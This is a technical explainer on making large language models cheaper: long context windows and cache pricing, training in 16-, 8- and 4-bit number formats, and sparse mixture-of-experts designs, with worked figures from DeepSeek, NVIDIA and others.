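Long windows matter most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task by repeatedly calling tools. Each result goes into the context, and the model needs the whole history at every step. A coding agent may also load many of a software project's files to follow a function across them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives such work as the reason for shrinking the cache.

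It lowers the price of input. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, Franzen (2026) reports that a million input tokens cost $0.15 if the model has to process them and $0.003 if their keys and values are still in storage. An agent that consults a 500,000-token history 200 times would use 100 million input tokens, which would cost $15 without the cache and $0.30 with it. At 890 bytes per token, the cache for this history takes up 445 megabytes, compared with 164 gigabytes at the rate of Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek keeps the cache on disk for at least 72 hours.

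The older alternative is to keep the context short. In retrieval, a search program picks out the passages that seem relevant, and the model reads only those. An agent can also replace its earlier history with a summary or discard it. When DeepSeek tested V4 on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, it capped the context at 512,000 tokens and discarded old context. For one security benchmark, it chose an agent program because of how that program condenses long sessions.

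Owen argues that for everyday programming, retrieval with a window of up to 200,000 tokens works better than loading a million tokens. The exceptions are questions about a whole project, such as finding every place that uses an outdated function. Subquadratic argues against retrieval using the example of a contract that defines a term on page 2, qualifies it on page 12 and makes an exception on page 46. A search may find each sentence but miss the connection between them. The objection is fair, but connecting scattered evidence is also what models do worst in long-context tests, so putting the whole contract in the window does not guarantee the right answer.

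Most businesses have not yet reached the limit. Whedon told Dotson that the companies Subquadratic works with typically use 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. Whedon's company sells longer windows and says that customers get better results when they supply more text.

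## Training with fewer bits per number

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores each number in its key-value cache in about four bits. Training with fewer bits is harder. A model doesn't change the numbers in its cache after storing them, but training makes a long series of tiny corrections to every weight, and rounding can erase those corrections.

### How chips store numbers

Neural networks calculate with floating-point numbers, which are scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, several give the exponent, and the rest give the fraction. Apart from the very smallest numbers and a few special codes, the value is

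± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

For example, 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³. More exponent bits extend the range to larger and smaller numbers, and more fraction bits put neighbouring numbers closer together.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Smallest above zero | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 (bfloat16) | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0078 |
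| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Apart from its sign, a 4-bit number can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Short formats can't represent some gradients, the numbers that the backward pass computes to correct the weights. Many gradients are too small for FP16 to represent and become zero, so their training signal is lost. Numbers that are too large become infinity, and an infinite gradient can permanently damage the weights.

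### The 16-bit recipe

*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017) showed how to train in FP16 without losing accuracy. The method keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. Each step rounds a copy of these weights to FP16 for the forward and backward passes, then applies the update to the master copy. Inside matrix multiplications, the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits.

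The master copy is needed because corrections are small compared with the weights. If a weight is 1 and the correction is 0.0003, the sum in FP16 rounds back to 1, because the next number FP16 can represent is about 1.001. After a thousand such corrections, the weight should be 1.3 but is still 1. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recognizer without the master copy, its accuracy was 80 percent worse in relative terms.

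Loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. The program multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same constant. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁶, or about 0.000000015, rounds to zero in FP16 because the format's smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴. If the program multiplies the loss by 8, the gradient becomes 2⁻²³, which FP16 can store. The program then converts the gradient to 32 bits and divides it by 8, which gives 2⁻²⁶ again.

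One object-detection network diverged without scaling, meaning that its loss rose instead of falling. With a scaling factor of 8, it scored 77.1 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for 32-bit training. A language model that was large for its time seemed to train normally without scaling for 300,000 steps before it went wrong, and a factor of 128 fixed the problem. Image classifiers needed no scaling.

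If the scaling factor is too large, gradients overflow. Modern programs therefore adjust it during training. As *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) explains, they raise the factor after a run of steps without an overflow and lower it as soon as one occurs.

BF16 made most of this unnecessary. It has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it can represent nearly all the same gradients. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) presents this as an advantage over FP16, whose need for loss scaling made it harder to move new applications to 16 bits. But BF16 is less precise than FP16. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are eight times as far apart, so the 32-bit master copy is still needed. The 2025 paper on FP16 argues for returning to that format because its greater precision reduces differences between the model during training and the same model when it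 is run.

### The memory sum

Most developers train with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds up what mixed-precision training with Adam has to store. The right-hand column applies that sum to a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3.

| Stored item | Bytes per parameter | 175 billion parameters |
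|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 350 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 350 GB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 700 GB |
| 32-bit average of gradients | 4 | 700 GB |
| 32-bit average of squared gradients | 4 | 700 GB |
| Total | 16 | 2,800 GB |

The total is 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 of the largest A100s. Training entirely in 32 bits would also take 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the weights, 4 for the gradients and 4 for each of the two averages. Mixed precision therefore doesn't reduce this part of the memory, because the master copy takes up as much as the shorter weights and gradients save.

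Training with 16-bit numbers saves memory on activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass. For GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the weights, gradients and optimizer data at 24 gigabytes and the activations for 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at 60 gigabytes. In 32 bits, the activations would take up about twice as much memory. Using 16 bits can also be faster. Narang and colleagues measured speedups of two to six times for single operations limited by arithmetic or memory bandwidth.

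Larger models needed a different solution. In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU processes different texts but stores the whole model and all its optimizer data. GPUs with 32 gigabytes ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. ZeRO, a method from Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes this duplication by having each GPU store only its share and exchange data with the others when it needs the rest. Its three stages work out as follows for a model with 175 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs.

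| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,800 GB |
| Master weights and Adam's averages | 702 GB |
| The gradients as well | 352 GB |
| The 16-bit weights as well | 2.7 GB |

ZeRO's last stage requires 50 percent more communication, but none of the stages changes the result of training. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran models of up to 170 billion parameters efficiently by combining the first two stages with some memory savings on activations and an older technique that splits individual layers among GPUs. The older technique alone was efficient only up to about 40 billion parameters. They calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs with 16 gigabytes each, but that training it could take more than a year.

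### Eight bits

E4M3 numbers range only from 0.002 to 448, so a single scaling factor for the whole network no longer works. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with a separate factor for each small block of numbers. NVIDIA used a similar recipe for comparison in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), with one factor for each 128 × 128 square of weights and each strip of 128 activations or gradients.

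For each block, the program found the largest number, divided the block by a factor that brought this number to 448, and rounded the results to 8 bits. DeepSeek's H800 chips then multiplied the 8-bit matrices, but they kept only about 14 bits when adding up the products, which was too few for long sums. So after every 128 products, the program moved the partial sum to the chip's ordinary 32-bit units and multiplied it by the blocks' factors there.

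DeepSeek used the lower precision for all three matrix multiplications in a layer, the one in the forward pass and the two in the backward pass that compute the gradients of the inputs and the weights. It kept the more sensitive parts, including attention, normalization, and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, at 16 or 32 bits. It also kept the master weights at 32 bits but reduced Adam's averages to 16.

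In its V3 technical report, DeepSeek says the loss from FP8 training stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from BF16 training. It measured this on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, because training V3 a second time in BF16 would have used more compute than FP8 saved.

### Four bits

Block size matters even more when there are only eight possible values. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the factor is 0.03 / 6 = 0.005, so a neighbour of 0.0021 becomes 0.42, rounds to 0.5 and is converted back to 0.0025. If the block also contains an outlier of 0.3, the factor is 0.05, and the same neighbour becomes 0.042 and rounds to zero.

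NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor, which must be a power of two. In NVFP4, each block has only 16 numbers, and the factor is an 8-bit floating-point number (E4M3), so it can match the block's largest number more closely. Including the scaling factors, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

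NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for NVFP4 adds four safeguards:

- About 15 percent of the layers, mostly near the end of the network, stay in BF16.
- A random Hadamard transform mixes numbers in groups of 16, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. The program applies it to both inputs when it computes the weight gradients, and the two transforms cancel out in the product.
- Weights share factors in 16 × 16 squares. The backward pass reads the weight matrix with rows and columns swapped, and squares give the same rounded weights in both directions.
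- Gradients use stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.3 up to 3 with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise down to 2. The average is right, whereas ordinary rounding would turn every 2.3 into 2 and let the errors add up.

With this recipe, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1 percent of an 8-bit version's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. On coding, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7 and the 8-bit model 59.5, a gap NVIDIA suspects is partly noise.

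*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, in which NVIDIA trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. A full 16-bit run for comparison would have been too expensive, so the developers copied the model at three points in training and trained each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss in 4-bit was less than 0.4 percent higher than in BF16. This comparison measures the gain from switching to BF16 partway through, which could be smaller than the gain from training in BF16 from the start.

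The run first diverged after about 8 trillion tokens, because a shortcut added up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 and small contributions were lost. It diverged again at about 16 trillion tokens, which the developers never explained. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop the second divergence, so they went back to an earlier copy of the model, started lowering the learning rate (the size of the corrections) sooner, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

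*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared training recipes on two models. The best recipe, which rounds gradients more accurately, improved on NVIDIA's earlier one by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points. With every layer in 4 bits, the smaller model trained well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. The ranking of the recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Short runs are therefore weak evidence that a 4-bit method works.

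| Model | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters (2025) | 10 trillion | 8-bit | under 1%, over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 20 trillion | 16-bit continuations | under 0.4% |
| 8 billion, improved recipe | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active, improved recipe | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |

### How much time four bits save

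Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit matrices four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones, depending on the version. Whole training runs speed up much less, because finding the scaling factors, rounding and rearranging the numbers take time, and other steps stay in 16 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speedup of roughly 20 percent for a model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, got a larger speedup by merging the rounding with neighbouring steps. These are his figures for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on up to 160 billion tokens.

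| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | – | – |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 software, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.4× | 0.87% |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 software | 27,600 | 1.5× | 1.34% |
| Hu's MXFP4 program | 37,200 | 2.0× | 2.11% |

Closing a loss gap of 1 or 2 percent can take many more training tokens. In an NVIDIA test on an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 ended about one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36 percent more tokens to catch up. At that rate, closing a gap of 2.11 percent would take about 90 percent more tokens, which would cancel nearly all of a twofold speedup, while closing a gap of 0.4 percent would take only about 13 percent more. The rate varies with the model and the length of the run, and Hu's much shorter runs could probably close the 2.11 percent gap with fewer tokens. NVIDIA also found that switching to BF16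 for the last part of training reduces the gap.

### Attention in low precision

The recipes above leave the attention calculation in 16 bits or more. Using fewer bits there brings smaller gains because softmax, already a bottleneck on Blackwell chips, does not get faster. *MpFA* reports that, for inference on texts of 64,000 tokens, attention with 4-bit numbers in both matrix multiplications should have been four times as fast as in 16 bits but ran at 0.87 times the speed. The program had to convert the softmax weights to 4 bits and move them to another part of the chip before multiplying them by the values. With 4 bits in the first multiplication and 8 in the second, attention ran 1.38 times as fast as in 16 bits.

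*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) reached 2.13 times the 16-bit speed in the forward pass, but a full training step of an 8-billion-parameter model was at most 1.14 times as fast. Every run that used MXFP4, a 4-bit format, for the softmax weights and values diverged, so Hu kept those in 8 bits.

Shared factors can also leak information past the mask that hides later tokens. If several tokens share a factor, a large number in a later token changes how the numbers in earlier ones are rounded. *FLAMIA* found that a model trained with such a leak had a lower loss when tested with the same kernel but a higher loss with exact attention. Its kernels let at most 32 neighbouring tokens share a factor and add protection where a leak would do the most harm. They use mainly 8-bit numbers and ran 1.10 to 1.40 times as fast as the best alternative on a B200. A 1-billion-parameter model trained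 with them on 100 billion tokens had a slightly higher loss.

### How few bits are enough

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits for *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) and found that rounding acts like making the model smaller. In their formula, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits; A, B, E, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data.

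loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The power of three stands for the weights, the activations, and the keys and values, each of which has its own γ in the full version. Suppose that the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P. Halving the bits then pays for twice as many parameters, and this is worthwhile as long as the effective number rises. With γ = 4, a value chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

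| Bits | Share of parameters that count | Effective parameters for the same cost (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.52 |

Because the share falls faster and faster, using fewer bits makes training less efficient below a certain point. Kumar and colleagues conclude that 16-bit training and the race to less than 4 bits "may be suboptimal". In their formula, the best number of bits does not depend on the budget unless model size is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds instead that the best number rises with the amount of training data.

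The exact floor is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues rounded only in the forward pass, used integers, and checked their formula on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on almost 800 times as many tokens, with block factors and other safeguards absent from their experiments. Better rounding can evidently lower the floor, but 4-bit training still depends on keeping some layers in 16 bits.

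The backward pass may limit how far precision can be reduced more than the forward pass does. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, prove for a simple linear model with averaged weights that stochastic rounding in the forward pass does not change the rate at which error falls with compute. Rounding in the backward pass can change that rate, so the harm it does can grow with scale. The model is far simpler than a transformer, but the result is consistent with the special handling of gradients in all the 4-bit recipes.

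### New capabilities or cheaper models

No one has shown a task that a model can do only because it was trained at low precision. The papers aim to match the same model trained in 16 or 32 bits. A training run the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's did not require four bits. That run took 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Two years earlier, Meta used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in BF16, a 16-bit format.

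Using fewer bits has also done little to ease the memory limit. Dory's developers kept the weights in 16 bits and the master copy, gradients and Adam's averages in 32 bits. This took 18 bytes per parameter, more than the 2017 recipe needed. Developers still fit large models in memory by splitting these values among GPUs.

The case for low precision as a source of new capabilities depends on combining several speedups. A twofold speedup allows a model only about 1.4 times as large to be trained in the same time. But the GPUs of 2017 ran 16-bit arithmetic up to eight times as fast as 32-bit, and Blackwell GPUs run 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, for a rated total of up to 32. That is close to the 40-fold speedup that graphics cards gave Cireşan and colleagues in 2010, and it would allow a model more than five times as large, although actual training runs get only part of the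 rated speedup.

Shorter numbers speed up arithmetic only on chips with circuits for that format. Some of the GPUs Narang and colleagues used had no fast 16-bit matrix units, so on those GPUs the shorter numbers saved memory and bandwidth but did not speed up arithmetic. Blackwell chips support 6-bit numbers but multiply them no faster than 8-bit ones. Even if a scaling law put the best precision at six bits, a developer using these chips would gain no arithmetic speed by choosing six over eight.

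## Sparse mixture-of-experts: more parameters without more computation per token

Shorter numbers reduce the resources each operation needs, but not the number of operations. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by running only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

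### How a layer chooses its experts

A sparse layer replaces the feed-forward network with n experts, each a feed-forward network with its own weights, and a small router. The router multiplies x, the list of numbers that represents the token, by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to one. The layer then runs those k experts and adds up their weighted outputs:

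y = Σ g_i(x) × E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the outputs are single numbers.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.731 | 10 | 7.31 |
| B | 1 | 0.269 | 20 | 5.38 |
| C | 0 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | not computed | 0 |

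The layer's output is 12.69. The layer stores the weights of four networks but runs only two of them for each token, and the router may send the next token to C and D instead. The router and the experts learn together by backpropagation, and any specialization by subject develops during training rather than being assigned.

In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers are sparse. Each sparse layer has 256 experts, of which 8 run for each token, plus one shared expert that always runs. An expert has three 7,168 × 2,048 matrices, or about 44 million parameters, so the experts hold 58 × 257 × 44 million, or 656 billion parameters, which is 98 percent of the model. The nine experts that run in each sparse layer account for 23 billion of the 37 billion parameters active for each token, and attention accounts for most of the rest.

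### Collapse, capacity and communication

Mixtures of experts date from 1991, but for a long time they saved little computation in practice. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) identified several obstacles and built the first very large sparse layers.

A router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it still more, while the others hardly learn. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts without preventing this, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. A penalty for uneven use reduced that to between 1.07 and 1.47 times in most versions and improved perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6.

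Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the penalty to

α × n × Σ f_i × P_i

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α is 0.01. With four experts and perfectly even use, n × Σ f_i × P_i is 1. If one expert gets 70 percent of both the tokens and the probability, and the others get 10 percent each, it is 2.08. Training can't adjust f_i directly, because choosing an expert is an all-or-nothing step, but it can lower the probabilities of the busy experts.

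A strong penalty also makes the model worse because it sends some tokens to unsuitable experts. DeepSeek's V3 technical report (2024) describes a way to rely much less on the penalty. The program adds a correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the correction by 0.001 if the expert was overloaded and raises it by 0.001 if the expert was underloaded. The correction affects which experts run but not the weights in the sum, which still come from the original scores.

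Sparse layers also need a limit on how many tokens an expert can process, because the programs for Google's TPUs fix the size of every matrix in advance. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a 25 percent margin, each expert has room for 312. If 400 tokens are assigned to expert A, 88 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged. Fedus and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of tokens usually overflowed and that small margins worked best, because unused room wastes computation. DeepSeek-V3 balanced the load on its experts well enough to process every token.

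The experts of a large model don't fit on one GPU, so every sparse layer has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and send the results back. Shazeer and colleagues point out that the amount of arithmetic an expert does for each number it sends or receives is proportional to the size of its hidden layer, so larger experts use the network more efficiently.

DeepSeek-V3's experts are small, and moving tokens between machines would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and transferred one batch's tokens while the GPUs computed on another batch, which avoided nearly all of the delay. The transfers still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

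### Growth from 2017 to 2026

The sparse models of 2017 were recurrent. One of them reached a perplexity of 34.1 on a standard collection of news sentences, slightly better than the best published result of 34.7 after the same number of passes through the data, and it used 6 percent as much computation per word. On 100 billion words of news, a model with 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters had a perplexity 39 percent lower than a dense model with the same computation. Doubling the number of experts, which brought the model to 137 billion parameters, raised the perplexity.

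*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) put experts into every other layer of a transformer that translated 100 languages into English. The paper's largest model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days on 2,048 TPU cores, or 22 core-years. The paper's best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5 core-years to train and translated less well. Increasing the number of parameters 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, increased the core-years of training only 3.6-fold.

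Fedus and colleagues sent each token to only one expert, although researchers had assumed that a router must compare at least two for it to learn. This halved the experts' work and simplified communication, and the team trained models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model with 32 experts diverged in low-precision BF16, but doing only the router's calculations in 32 bits made it stable at the same speed.

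In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split the experts into smaller ones. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of the resulting 64 allows 4.4 billion, with the same amount of computation. They also introduced shared experts that run for every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. When they switched off the shared expert in a trained model and ran one more of the others instead, the loss rose from 1.81 to 2.41.

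DeepSeek-V3 and the large models that followed keep most of their parameters inactive for each token. The last column shows how much more arithmetic training would take if every parameter were active.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | All active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 2 trillion | 6× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 18× |
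| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 31× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 10× |

### The DeepSeek-V3 training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, mostly in 8-bit precision. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days. Extending the context window took another 119,000 GPU-hours and the later training stages 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $5.6 million. This widely quoted figure covers only the final run, not earlier research or test runs.

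The rule of thumb puts the training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for the same tokens, about 18 times as much. At the speed of the actual run, that would have taken 48 million GPU-hours, or 2.7 years on DeepSeek's cluster, and cost $97 million. A dense model might run somewhat faster than this because it would have less data to send between machines, but DeepSeek still could not have trained it on that cluster in a reasonable time.

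The efficiency gain from sparsity depends on how much the inactive parameters contribute. It may be less than 18-fold, because a dense model of the same total size would probably have been better than V3, and a smaller dense model might have been as good.

### What the extra parameters buy

Fedus and colleagues measured the benefit of adding experts while keeping the computation per token constant.

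| Total parameters | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.22 billion (dense) | 1.636 |
| 1.1 billion | 1.505 |
| 2.0 billion | 1.474 |
| 3.8 billion | 1.444 |
| 7.4 billion | 1.432 |
| 14.7 billion | 1.427 |

The first fivefold increase in parameters lowered the loss by 0.131, and the next thirteenfold increase by only 0.078. The point at which the benefit levels off seems to depend on the amount of training data. In the 2017 experiments, extra experts stopped helping much beyond a billion parameters when the models were trained on about a billion words, but kept helping up to 68 billion parameters with 100 billion words. The design of the experts also affects the loss. With equal total and active parameters, Dai and colleagues reached a loss of 1.808 with small experts and a shared one, compared with 1.867 for GShard's design. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers have recently found better ways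 to increase the number of experts, and that these improvements may also depend on scale.

The extra parameters seem to help most with remembering facts. Jelassi and colleagues (2024) make this claim in the title of their paper, *Mixture of Parrots: Experts improve memorization more than reasoning*. Small models that Dai and colleagues trained on the same 100 billion tokens fit this pattern. The dense model in the right-hand column has as many feed-forward weights as the sparse model has in its experts, but uses all of them for every token.

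| | Small dense model | Sparse model | Large dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOPs per 2,000 tokens | 2.9 | 4.3 | 24.6 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 4.9 | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| NaturalQuestions (recalling facts) | 1.4 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| RACE-middle (reading comprehension) | 38.8 | 44.0 | 46.3 |
| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 29.0 | 31.7 | 33.0 |

On TriviaQA, the sparse model did as well as the large dense one with about a sixth of the computation. On the reading tests, it improved on the small model by only about two thirds as much as the large one did. But the differences are small, and none of these models could reason well enough for a real test.

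A larger comparison used two models trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeekMoE 16B needed 40 percent of the computation of DeepSeek 7B, a dense model, and recalled more facts, scoring 64.8 to 59.7 on TriviaQA. It was also slightly ahead on math word problems, 18.8 to 17.4, which doesn't fit a simple division between knowledge and reasoning. But it did worse on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 45.0 to 48.2, and on two similar exams in Chinese, possibly because experts enlarge only the feed-forward networks, while attention, which relates the question to the answer choices, was smaller than in the dense model.

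Fedus and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their two largest models, which had 1.6 trillion and 395 billion parameters. The smaller one did at least seven times as much computation per token. The two predicted text about equally well, but the smaller one correctly answered 89.6 percent of questions about a given passage, compared with 87.7 percent for the larger one. The researchers concluded that when large sparse models got better at predicting text, their results improved more readily on knowledge tasks than on reasoning tasks. Their models smaller than these two had improved on most tests of both kinds.

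A fact about a minor battle matters for very few tokens, so the weights that store it can go unused for the rest. But working through a problem takes computation on every token, and extra experts add neither active parameters nor layers. Going from 8 experts to 256 therefore doesn't increase the number of sequential steps a transformer can carry out in one pass, a limit Merrill and Sabharwal analysed.

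Sparse models can still reason well. DeepSeek reported that V3 had the best mathematics scores of any model that did not write out long reasoning before answering. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, as many as a fairly large dense model, and it also learned from worked solutions by R1, a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length.

### How large the gain is

Published estimates of the gain in training efficiency range from less than 2x to about 11x. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing against different dense models.

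| Sparse model | Dense model | Gain | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base | T5-Base, same FLOPs per token | 7 | time |
| Switch-Base | T5-Large, 3.5 times the FLOPs per token | 2.5 | time |
| Switch-C | T5-XXL | 4 | time |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | DeepSeek 7B, same data | 2.5 | FLOPs |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B | DeepSeek 67B | 3.5 to 5.5 | FLOPs |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | GPU-hours |

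The sevenfold gain is the best-known result of the Switch paper, and Sanderson and colleagues use it as their estimate. It shows that a sparse model learns much faster than a dense model that does the same arithmetic for each token. But a developer with seven times the compute would get a better dense model by training a larger one than by training T5-Base for longer, and the advantage over T5-Large was only 2.5 times. The larger model is the fairer baseline because the compute-equivalent gain is meant to measure how much compute the old method would need to match the new one.

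Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain is at most twofold. They didn't train any sparse models but relied on earlier studies, one of which found slightly less than a twofold gain and another considerably less. They gave less weight to a study that reported a larger gain because it had not compared models at equal compute. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, starts from their figure and suggests a threefold gain for DeepSeek-V3 because its design is more refined.

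The elevenfold figure is the least reliable of the estimates. It comes from dividing the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B by the 2.788 million that DeepSeek used for V3, which performed at least as well. The two models differ in much more than their experts. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly in 8-bit precision, which in theory doubles the speed of the matrix multiplications. V3 also used latent attention, learned to predict two tokens at a time, and had different training data. Some of its reasoning ability came from R1, whose own training is not included in the 2.788 million hours. On the other hand, Meta used H100s, which are more powerful than DeepSeek's H800s, so in that respect comparing hours understates the difference.

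Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, so they prefer the Switch figure. In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) credits V3's low cost to several innovations together.

The comparison within DeepSeek is cleaner because the data was the same, and its result of 2.5 matches the one for T5-Large. The gain may increase with model size. DeepSeekMoE 145B matched a 67-billion-parameter dense model with 28.5 percent, and perhaps only 18.2 percent, of the computation, although Dai and colleagues call this a preliminary experiment. Sanderson and colleagues also classify mixture-of-experts as an innovation that helps mainly at large scale, but they lacked the compute to train such a model and test this. Large scale is not a requirement, since Fedus and colleagues found some benefit with as few as two experts.

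The size of the gain affects whether sparsity made a model like V3 possible or only cheaper to train. At a gain of 2.5 to 4, training an equally good dense model on DeepSeek's cluster would have taken about four and a half to seven months, which is slow but feasible. At a gain of 11, it would have taken around 20 months, longer than the 14 to 15 months that Sevilla and colleagues consider the longest sensible run. The better-controlled comparisons support the lower range, so sparsity probably made V3 much cheaper to train without being the only way to build it.

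### The cost of storing every expert

Like Trinity Large, DeepSeek-V3 has to keep all its weights in memory, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would do the same amount of arithmetic per token and fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

A small deployment also makes poor use of the chips. If tokens spread evenly and each one uses 8 of 256 experts, one user's token uses about 3 percent of the experts in a layer, while tokens from 100 users together use about 96 percent. The chips must then read nearly all the weights from memory to produce one token for each user. Each expert processes only about three tokens, while a GPU like the H100 needs roughly 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Reaching 300 tokens per expert would take 9,600 simultaneous users, compared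 with 300 users for a dense model with 37 billion parameters.

DeepSeek therefore serves V3 on many GPUs. It uses at least 32 to read prompts and at least 320, each holding one expert per layer, to write answers. DeepSeek keeps extra copies of the busiest experts and periodically updates which ones it copies, for example every ten minutes. Even so, when the model is writing, an expert usually processes no more than 256 tokens at a time, and reading from memory remains the bottleneck.

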